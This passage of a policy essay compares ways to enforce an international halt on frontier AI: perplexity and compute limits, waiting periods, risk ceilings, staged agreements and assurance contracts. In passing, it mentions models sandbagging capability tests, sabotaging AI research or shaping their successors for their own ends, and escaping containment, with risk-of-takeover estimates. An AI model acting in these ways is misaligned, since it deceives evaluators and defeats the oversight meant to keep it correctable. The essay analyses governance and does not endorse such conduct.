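Developers can usually forecast a run's final loss from much smaller runs, so they would often know in advance that it would cross a limit. But they cannot forecast what the model will be able to do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He extrapolated his 0.68 to 0.70 range from recent progress, so a limit there would be an informed guess about where danger begins.

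OpenAI's figures give a reason to doubt that perplexity is enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi found little difference in perplexity on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, they could have built most of what followed without breaking the agreement. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

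thezvi also doubts that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since so much else was improving at the same time. The graph may also mislead, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

### Comparing scores between companies

The tokenizer causes even more trouble when companies compare scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Anthropic's models therefore make more predictions per page, each easier on average, and score lower per token even when they predict the page no better. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, explains more generally that changing the vocabulary is enough to change perplexity, so scores from different vocabularies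 are not comparable.

Suppose Alder and Birch test their models on the same file of 12,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English text or code). Alder's tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and Birch's averages 3. Dividing a loss per token by the number of bytes per token, and then by ln 2 (about 0.693), converts it into bits per byte.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
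| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Total loss on the file | 2,400 | 2,640 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.317 |

If both companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 nats per token, Birch would have broken the agreement and Alder would not have, even though Alder's model predicts the file better. A fair limit would be the same per byte for both companies. Alder's 0.70 nats per token is 0.175 nats per byte, or about 0.25 bits per byte. The equivalent limit for Birch is 0.525 nats per token.

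Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also suggested that companies might report bits per byte. He published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He could compare the two directly only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to test on OpenAI's private code.

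Other companies would need a shared test text, and they would have to negotiate which one to use, because a company that trains mostly on code will do better on code than one that trains mostly on novels. Developers can prepare for the test if the text is public, but outsiders cannot check the score if the text stays inside one company. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays the objection that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. An outside body could keep a secret text and run the tests itself, but it would need access to every company's models.

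A limit also gives companies a reason to cheat by making a powerful model score poorly, whereas in an ordinary ranking they would cheat to score well. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about.

Simple arithmetic supports him. A developer could mix 5% uniform guessing over all tokens into its model's predictions. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by up to −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. That could make a model with a loss of 0.70 look like one with a loss of 0.75. An inspector who saw only the score would miss this trick, though one who could examine the model would probably find it. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most other plausible measures.

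The score would also become harder to interpret as models improved. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and Pachocki does not know the lowest possible loss. If it is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the error that better models could still remove. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55%. A treaty that lowered the permitted loss in equal steps could therefore allow much larger advances at some steps than at others.

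Tests of what models can do would measure the danger more directly. The AI Futures Project suggests using a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on the ability to automate AI research. But inspectors can run such tests only after a model exists, and models soon score too high for the tests to be useful. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era. Companies might also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project believes inspectors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research records. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but named no concrete alternative to perplexity, according to thezvi, and it had published no perplexity scores of its own by early December.

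### A limit relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, in a statement OpenAI published on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed a different limit, on how smart superintelligence becomes *relative to people*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit would therefore remain after researchers had solved alignment, whereas most other proposals would let development continue once it was safe. It could rise as safety methods improved or as people became more capable.

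They favoured measuring the thresholds by perplexity, their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. The conditions for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He expected monitoring and alignment to hold back progress first, and thought society would have to decide soon afterwards how much smarter than people it wanted AI to become.

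The comparison with IQ is partly misleading, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and perplexity does not. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than their human participants did. By that measure, AI surpassed people long before anyone would have called it superintelligent. A limit set relative to human ability would need tasks that both people and models attempt. The parties would have to agree on which tasks count, because models are far ahead of people on some and behind on others.

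### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets developers train a model but delays their use of it. In November Amodei specified a length for the "speed limit" he had suggested for recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days. His proposed legislation would apply the longer wait to models much more capable than their predecessors. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

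The company can keep working during the wait with its older models, so it loses less time than the number of days suggests. Let w be the wait and k the factor by which the new model speeds up research compared with the old one. In w days of waiting, the company does work that would have taken w/k days with the new model. It therefore loses

w × (1 − 1/k)

days.

| Speed-up from the new model (k) | Time lost to a 14-day wait | Time lost to a 90-day wait |
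|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 | about 13 days | 81 days |

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which gives a rough idea of the current value of k. If three successive models contributed equally to that doubling, each made research about 1.26 times as fast. On that assumption, Anthropic loses only about three days per model under its voluntary rule.

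But the rule slows research more as the danger it addresses grows. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set research back by almost the full 90 days. Because better algorithms make the rule stricter, it stays effective for longer than a fixed limit on compute would. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have little reason to object to the rule, because they would expect it to hardly slow anything. The rule would also delay the moment at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor for its own ends, and the public would probably get each model before its developer used it for AI research.

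Waiting periods do not limit how large a jump a company makes in a single training run. A model capable of escaping is dangerous from the first day, even if the company waits to use it. Waiting periods also do not cover discoveries that people make themselves.

It is easy to record when a training run finishes, but harder to see what staff do with the model afterwards. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. A company could also split a large advance into updates that are each too small to count as a new frontier model. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify how a company uses its models, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

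### Risk ceilings

All of these limits are indirect ways to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule, if a government could run it well, would limit that chance directly. Several outside assessors would get employee-like access to each company and estimate the existential risk from its work over a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates. A company whose average exceeded a set ceiling would have to change something, but it could choose what. For example, it might train more slowly, withdraw a suspect model from internal use, or switch to a design that needed ten times the computing power but was easier to monitor.

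Assessors have to judge risks in advance, because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that has ended human control. They would rely heavily on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might have to show what it would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, and why its managers could be trusted to do it.

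The group's example of a ceiling is a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. It imagines that AI would take about 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outclassing top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of takeover. It supposes that regulation could cut that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The ceiling roughly matches that figure, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42).

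The group acknowledges that a 1% risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash. The example shows how little safety the group thinks the United States could achieve by acting alone, and it is a poor model for an agreement in which rivals also stop.

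The ceiling also works only as well as the assessors judge risk. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 2.1%, twice the ceiling. Without the most worried assessor, the average is 0.6% and the company can continue. There is no record of past AI takeovers to show which assessor is most accurate, so whoever picks and weights the assessors has great power over the result. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and it warns that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit would be much harder to abuse in that way because it applies the same number to everyone.

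Amodei's legislative principles also include risk assessments. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and have the power to block their training or release. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough. He doubts that any written requirements could stop a determined company from complying only on paper. He cites Anthropic as a warning, because it wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate one that it treats as the real one.

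### How the limits compare

| Limit | How measurable it is | How well it resists gaming | How close it is to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, and before the run begins | High for very large runs | Low, and lower as algorithms improve |
| Share of compute | Medium, with auditors inside the company | Medium, because uses overlap | Low to medium |
| Perplexity | High, given a shared text and scores per byte | Low if companies test themselves, medium if outsiders do | Medium, but it misses reasoning and later training |
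| Capability tests | Medium, and only once a model exists | Medium, because of sandbagging | Medium to high for the abilities tested |
| Waiting period | High for dates, medium for use | Medium, because of the exemptions | High for self-improvement, low for other dangers |
| Risk ceiling | Low | Low to medium, depending on the assessors | High if the estimates are sound |

For a halt, it matters most that the limit applies before a dangerous model exists, which favours limiting training compute. Perplexity can serve as an early warning if developers forecast it honestly, but a surprising score at the end of a run comes too late to prevent the model, and someone may steal the weights even if the company never releases it. Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on what models can do because developers would keep improving their algorithms while staying within it, and a rival who stole those algorithms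 could advance suddenly. He prefers caps on compute, followed by delays in deployment.

An agreement could also use compute and perplexity as checks on each other. Suppose it allowed training runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP and required developers to submit each finished model to an outside test, scored in bits per byte. If models trained at the limit scored clearly better than models trained at the same limit a year earlier, inspectors would have direct evidence that better algorithms had weakened the limit, and the parties could lower it by a corresponding amount. Separate tests would have to cover reasoning and later training. Risk assessors could advise on where to set the limits, but a breach would still depend on a quantity that both sides could count.

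## How a halt is divided into steps

Once the parties have chosen a limit, they can impose it all at once or in steps. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first risks the whole million on the other's honesty, so perhaps neither pays. If they divide the gift into many small payments, each can test the other while risking only one payment at a time.

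Dividing a halt into steps also lets inspectors practise on easy tasks, such as counting chips, before any country's security depends on their work. Governments can take the early steps before they are willing to sign a full agreement. Scher and colleagues describe how their own draft agreement could come about this way as political will grows.

### An example with four steps

In the lower-danger case, Alder and Birch each get 5 units if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets −1. Suppose each company also deposits 1 unit with a bank, which returns it at the end if inspectors have found no cheating. If the companies are to stop in one large step, Alder gets 5 by keeping its word and 6 by cheating (7 minus the lost deposit), so it does better by cheating.

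Now suppose the companies stop in four equal steps, each worth a quarter as much, and inspectors expose any cheating before the next step begins. Each company gets 1.25 for every step on which both are honest. A company that cheats gets 1.75 for that step, but then the deal ends, both companies race, and each gets 0.5 for every remaining step.

| When Alder cheats | Earned before cheating | Earned by cheating | Earned afterwards | Deposit | Total |
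|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.00 | – | – | returned | 5.00 |
| On one large step | 0 | 7.00 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| On small step 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.50 | −1 | 2.25 |
| On small step 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.00 | −1 | 3.00 |
| On small step 3 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.50 | −1 | 3.75 |
| On small step 4 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 0 | −1 | 4.50 |

Alder now does worse by cheating on any of the four steps than by being honest. Birch is also safer, since it would lose 0.75 units instead of 3 if Alder cheated.

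The last step remains a problem because a company that cheats on it has no later steps to lose, so only the deposit deters it. Without the deposit, Alder would earn 5.5 by cheating on step 4, and both companies can work this out in advance. If each expects the other to cheat on step 4, step 3 is in effect the last one, and cheating there earns 4.75, compared with 4.25 for honesty. The same reasoning then applies to step 2 and step 1. Real people are slower to reach this conclusion. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had students play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, and most learned to cooperate until shortly before the end. But as they gained experience, they began to cheat earlier.

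With n equal steps, a party that cheats on the last one gains 2/n units, so the deposit has to be larger than that. One step needs a deposit above 2 units, four steps need more than 0.5, and twenty need more than 0.1. The deposit could be money or anything else the parties would lose by cheating at the end, such as a right to take part when training resumes.

The example assumes that the steps are equally valuable, which may be wrong for AI. If the last step carried half the total value, cheating on it would gain 1 unit, so the deposit would have to be twice as large. Slow inspection also makes cheating more attractive. If inspectors took as long as two steps to find a breach, Alder could cheat on steps 3 and 4 together and end up with 5, the same as if it had been honest. Each step should therefore last at least as long as inspectors need to find a breach. If they need 60 days, four steps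 take about eight months.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Three recent plans arrange the steps differently. MIRI's draft agreement ends in a halt that could last for decades. Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, developers slow down together, halt for about five years and then resume. Amodei's plan involves only pacing.

The MIRI draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of the coalition's governing council. States would have to ban large training runs, restrict research, and place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

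A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the detailed rules, subject to the council's veto. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Responses could range from closer monitoring and sanctions to military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

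An appendix outlines six stages that could lead to this agreement and eventually beyond it. Scher and colleagues present the stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

| Stage | What happens | What training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on vital systems such as power grids. They start tracking chips and researching verification. | None |
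| 2 | They open secure lines between officials, report confidentially each year on important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs. | None |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used. | None |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. | All new training above the limit |
| 5 | Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse and the concentration of power. | The same |
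| 6 | The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely. | Development resumes |

No training stops until stage 4. The parties risk little in the first three stages, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of how they will behave once the limit requires them to give something up. In terms of the example above, the plan has three very small steps followed by a very large one. The early stages can show that the inspection methods work, but they cannot remove most of the temptation to cheat at stage 4.

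The draft does divide one part of stage 4, chip registration, into steps. Owners of the largest clusters would have to register first, because they could break the limit fastest.

| Clusters larger than this (in H100 equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
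| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The deadlines work well for the smallest clusters in each group. Authorities would reach a cluster of just over 1,000 chips shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. But a cluster of 9,000 chips could finish one in about 1.3 days and would not have to register until day 10. Early preparation is therefore important, and Scher and colleagues want governments to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so these deadlines would still cover most chips quickly.

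MIRI separately proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the capacity to halt AI development on demand. The draft agreement lists work that could begin now. Governments could track chips, fund trial inspections that use satellite data, and develop tamper-resistant hardware that shows what a chip is being used for. American and Chinese officials could set up AI hotlines, and both countries could refrain from building secret data centres that inspectors would later have to find.

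None of this preparatory work requires a government to give up AI development, but a government can use it as a reason to postpone deciding whether to halt. An off switch needs both equipment and an agreed trigger, and MIRI's list recommends only funding research on trigger points for safety measures.

The coalition would grow in stages too. MIRI estimates that a halt by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a halt by the United States and China might last a couple of years before somebody else did. If so, the two governments could start without everyone else but would have only a couple of years to bring them in.

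### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario in which superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough for the world to prepare. The group's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

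The two governments reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. The auditing technology would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario but does not speak for the group. The group estimates that the two sides could find 98.5% of existing chips.

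In the early 2030s, developers train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. They stop in 2035, when AI has reached about the level of the best human experts, and use large numbers of these models to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over a few extremely dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Development then continues to superintelligence.

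Plan A therefore lets AI become much more capable before it stops, so that the models available during the pause can do a great deal of safety research. However, the developers might go past the intended level without noticing, since they can test a model's abilities only after training it. To guard against this, the plan relies on keeping the models in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The group does not expect these defences to hold a superintelligence.

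*AI 2040* also contrasts this course with a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for resuming development within a decade or two. The agreement could collapse, as arms control agreements have. A country could make a breakthrough with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware a university might own.

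MIRI also worries about cheaper training, but would still design the halt to last for decades if necessary. MIRI and Plan A's supporters disagree about whether the agreement is likely to fail before researchers solve alignment. If it is, Plan A's early restart makes sense, but if alignment takes 30 years, a restart in 2040 would come far too soon. Plan A's restart depends on confidence in alignment as well as on the date, so its supporters could accept a longer pause. They would then face the risks that made them choose a short one.

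Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo replied that his group had aimed for careful analysis and hoped others would turn it into a more persuasive plan. One reader of the announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave AI companies in private hands. The scenario assumes that America makes good decisions throughout, so it is better evidence about what a workable order of steps might look like than about whether governments would follow it.

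Soon afterwards, the AI Futures Project suggested starting with American regulation instead. *AI 2040* puts the agreement with China before serious American regulation, but in the group's later proposals the United States could begin with a temporary domestic pause, then move to the group's compute shares or nine-month wait, and eventually to its risk ceiling. The United States would try to extend the rules to other countries as early as possible. The group argues that limits on American companies would slow China even without an agreement, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

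### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan begins with inspection. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps may overlap or happen in a different order.

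The first step is under way. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord advocated similar measures across the industry. For the second step, he outlined legislation that would let a regulator block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers this to limits on compute but proposes no specific thresholds. The third step has barely begun, although Amodei welcomed the American plan for an incident hotline with China.

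This order lets evaluators learn to inspect companies before anybody agrees on a limit. A company can also accept inspection without falling behind, because it doesn't have to stop development. But without a common limit, evaluators can check a company only against standards it has already accepted, and these may be inadequate.

The final step has a more serious weakness. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against the theft and copying of American models. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI partly so that they can shape its rules. Chip controls may give democracies bargaining power, but they also mean that China gets little from the first two steps in return for which it might make a concession. China also has reason to suspect that a later request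 to slow down is meant to preserve the American lead.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that dangers on the scale Amodei describes cannot be confined to one coalition. It calls for the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification before the next major leap in capability, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A UN process would include more countries from the start, but it would need many more of them to agree. Other critics think Amodei asks too little of companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted Representative Casar's demand for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A regulator could stop an individual model under Amodei's proposals, but he has said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

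### What happened to earlier staged agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in July 1991, when each had more than 10,000 strategic nuclear warheads by the treaty's counting rules. The treaty took effect in December 1994 and limited each side to 9,150 warheads within three years, 7,950 within five and 6,000 within seven. Inspectors checked each side's declared numbers in spring 1995, more than two years before the first limit applied. The United States and Russia met the final limit on time in December 2001, although the Soviet Union had broken up before the cuts began.

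Each side kept thousands of warheads after every step, so a rival could not have gained a decisive advantage by hiding a few dozen. The cuts were also hard to reverse. Crews destroyed missile silos and cut up bombers, then left the remains in the open for 90 days so that the other side could see them by satellite. Another treaty, START II, would have continued the cuts in two more phases, but Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences. START I survived because its cuts were worth having even without the later ones, and it remained in force until 2009.

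New START took effect in February 2011 and had no intermediate limits. The United States and Russia each had seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, and both met the February 2018 deadline. In the meantime they exchanged data and hosted each other's inspectors, so they could build confidence in the checks without a schedule of small cuts. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later.

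Inspectors can count and destroy AI chips, as they can missiles. This does not work for trained models, because a developer can delete one in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. A hidden model might also help its owner design a better one, which a hidden missile could not do, so a small breach could grow in importance between one step and the next.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. Industrialised countries were to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Governments later tightened this schedule, agreeing in 1990 to end consumption by 2000 and in 1992 to move that date to 1996. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the early controls and received money to help them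 change. They ended nearly all their CFC use by 2010.

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 could take a first step without accepting a complete ban. They could also tighten the limits on substances already covered without waiting for every country to ratify a new treaty. An AI agreement could do the same by starting with a high limit and lowering it as inspection improved. But CFCs caused harm gradually and roughly in proportion to the amount released, so a 20% cut was useful by itself, whereas a 20% cut in training compute might only delay a dangerous model by a few months. Industry also had substitutes for CFCs, and no country could dominate the others by producing more of them.

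The Montreal Protocol could also tolerate slow detection. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. An AI agreement might fail if a breach went unnoticed for six years.

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze the reactor and other plants it could use to make plutonium for bombs. In return, it would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two reactors less suited to making bomb material. North Korea would allow full inspection of its past nuclear work only after much of the reactor project was complete, and it would finish dismantling its own plants only when the new reactors were ready.

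Inspectors confirmed the freeze, which lasted eight years. But the decisive steps came last and depended on the construction of new reactors, which fell so far behind schedule that builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and its old reactor was running again by the end of February 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions were not enough to make it give up.

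A halt that leaves AI chips serving customers would resemble this freeze, because the equipment stays in place. It could be even easier to reverse, since an owner with 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's training limit in little more than a day. If the parties want more warning than that, an early step has to change the hardware, for example by removing the fast connections between chips or moving the chips to inspected buildings. Better algorithms could play the role of the uranium programme, providing another route to a dangerous model while inspectors watched the largest training runs. The parties' motives are less comparable, because one small country was trading a weapons programme for aid, whereas the leading AI powers would all have to give up similar things to one another.

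The Iran nuclear deal began with a small interim agreement between Iran and six world powers in November 2013. Iran stopped its most advanced uranium enrichment and diluted or converted the uranium it had already enriched to that level. It received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments, some of which depended on inspectors confirming its progress. After the full agreement in July 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Other countries lifted the main nuclear sanctions only in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed these steps.

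That order protected each side against cheating at the start, but it could not keep the deal from collapsing after a change of government in Washington. The United States left in May 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran remained within the main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits in steps about two months apart, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed 3.67% and close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

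Some of the parties' concessions were also easier to reverse than others. The United States could restore sanctions almost at once, while Iran needed years to rebuild its stockpile. In an AI agreement, a company that gave up its chips would be in Iran's position if its rival had only promised not to train. Iran's negotiating partners could estimate from the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. This gave them a great advantage over anyone negotiating about AI, because nobody can yet calculate how far a given model is from being able to escape human control.

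### Whether there is time for steps

Staging may be too slow for AI. The parties to START I began negotiating in 1982 and completed its reductions 19 years later. Amodei warned in September 2026 that dangerous swarms of AI agents might be only six to twelve months away. Even Plan A leaves little room for delay, since its agreement comes in 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. MIRI's stages have no dates, so nobody can tell whether the fourth would come in time.

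One reply is to stop first and negotiate the details afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could make its companies slow down now, with almost no preparation, and improve the rules later. The Iranian case offers some support, since the interim freeze began less than two months after the parties agreed to it, while the full agreement took another 18 months. Preparation can also make negotiations much faster. Negotiators completed the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing in ten days in Moscow, after their governments had discussed such a ban for years.

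Some steps can also happen at the same time. Amodei wants companies to start setting standards while legislators are still writing laws, and a government could track chips throughout. These replies are convincing for what one country can do at home, but less so for a halt between the United States and China. A quick freeze would have to rely on existing inspection methods, and both sides would have reason to keep it short until they had better ones.

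The four-step example shows roughly how waiting raises the deposits needed. If the parties have a year before AI becomes too dangerous and inspectors need 90 days to expose a breach, the parties have time for four steps and need deposits above 0.5 units. If they have only six months, they have time for two steps and need deposits above 1 unit. Cutting the inspection time to 45 days would make four steps possible again, which is a good reason to test inspection methods before anyone has agreed to stop.

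## How companies can bind themselves to stop together

Dividing a halt into steps limits what each company risks once the halt has begun, but one company still has to sign first. An *assurance contract* removes most of the danger of signing first. Companies sign the same conditional commitment to stop, which binds none of them until a set number have signed. Crowdfunding websites work similarly when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

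### Five companies and a threshold of four

Suppose three more invented companies, Cedar, Damson and Elm, join Alder and Birch at the frontier. Each of the five starts with 5 units. A company that races takes 1 unit of business from every company that has stopped. It also adds 1 unit of expected harm from an AI catastrophe to all five, including itself.

| Companies that stop | Each company that stops gets | Each company that races gets |
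|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

Without a contract, the companies are in another prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 more units by racing than by stopping, no matter how many of the others stop, so all five race and end up with 0.

Now suppose they can sign a contract that takes effect at four signatures. If fewer than four sign, everyone keeps racing and gets 0, as before. If four sign, each signatory gets 3, and if five sign, each gets 5. The contract removes the risk that worries companies most, which is stopping alone and losing 3. Alder's best choice now depends on how many of the others sign.

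| Other companies that sign | Alder gets by signing | Alder gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

If Alder expects all four others to sign, it does better by staying out and taking their customers. Suppose each of the others signs with probability q, independently. Alder's signature is decisive with probability 4q³(1 − q) and unnecessary with probability q⁴. Signing gains 3 units in the first case and loses 3 in the second, so Alder should sign only if 4(1 − q) > q, or q < 0.8. If all five companies sign with probability 0.8, the contract takes effect about 74% of the time. It fails the other 26% of the time, even though every company would have been better off with it.

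A threshold of five would remove the temptation to stay out, because the others would stop only if Alder signed. But it would give every company a veto, including one that doubted the danger or wanted concessions in return for signing. With a threshold of three, a group of just three would still gain (1 unit each instead of 0), but the other two companies could keep racing. A threshold of two would leave the signatories worse off than if all the companies had raced.

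In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a variant called the *dominant assurance contract*. A sponsor, which could be a government or foundation, pays the signatories only if too few companies sign. With a threshold of five, Alder would do better by signing, whatever the other companies did, because it would get either 5 units or the sponsor's payment instead of 0.

The example treats the five companies as equals, but real companies are not. If four stopped and the one with the most chips did not, it could build the dangerous model by itself. A contract can address this by naming companies that must sign before it takes effect, or by counting the signatories' computing power as well as their number. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required both a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001,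 it could not take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it and has never entered into force. Naming the parties that matter most prevents a halt without them, but it gives them more bargaining power.

The contract also does not reduce the incentive to cheat. Once it is in force, any signatory that secretly resumes racing gains 3 units, so the expected penalty must exceed 3 units to deter cheating. A clause could release the other signatories if fewer than four companies were complying, which would limit their losses, but one company's breach might then end the halt for everyone.

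### Coordinated pausing

An assurance contract settles when companies become bound, but they also need to agree on what would make them stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a failed safety test as the trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises their scheme in five steps:

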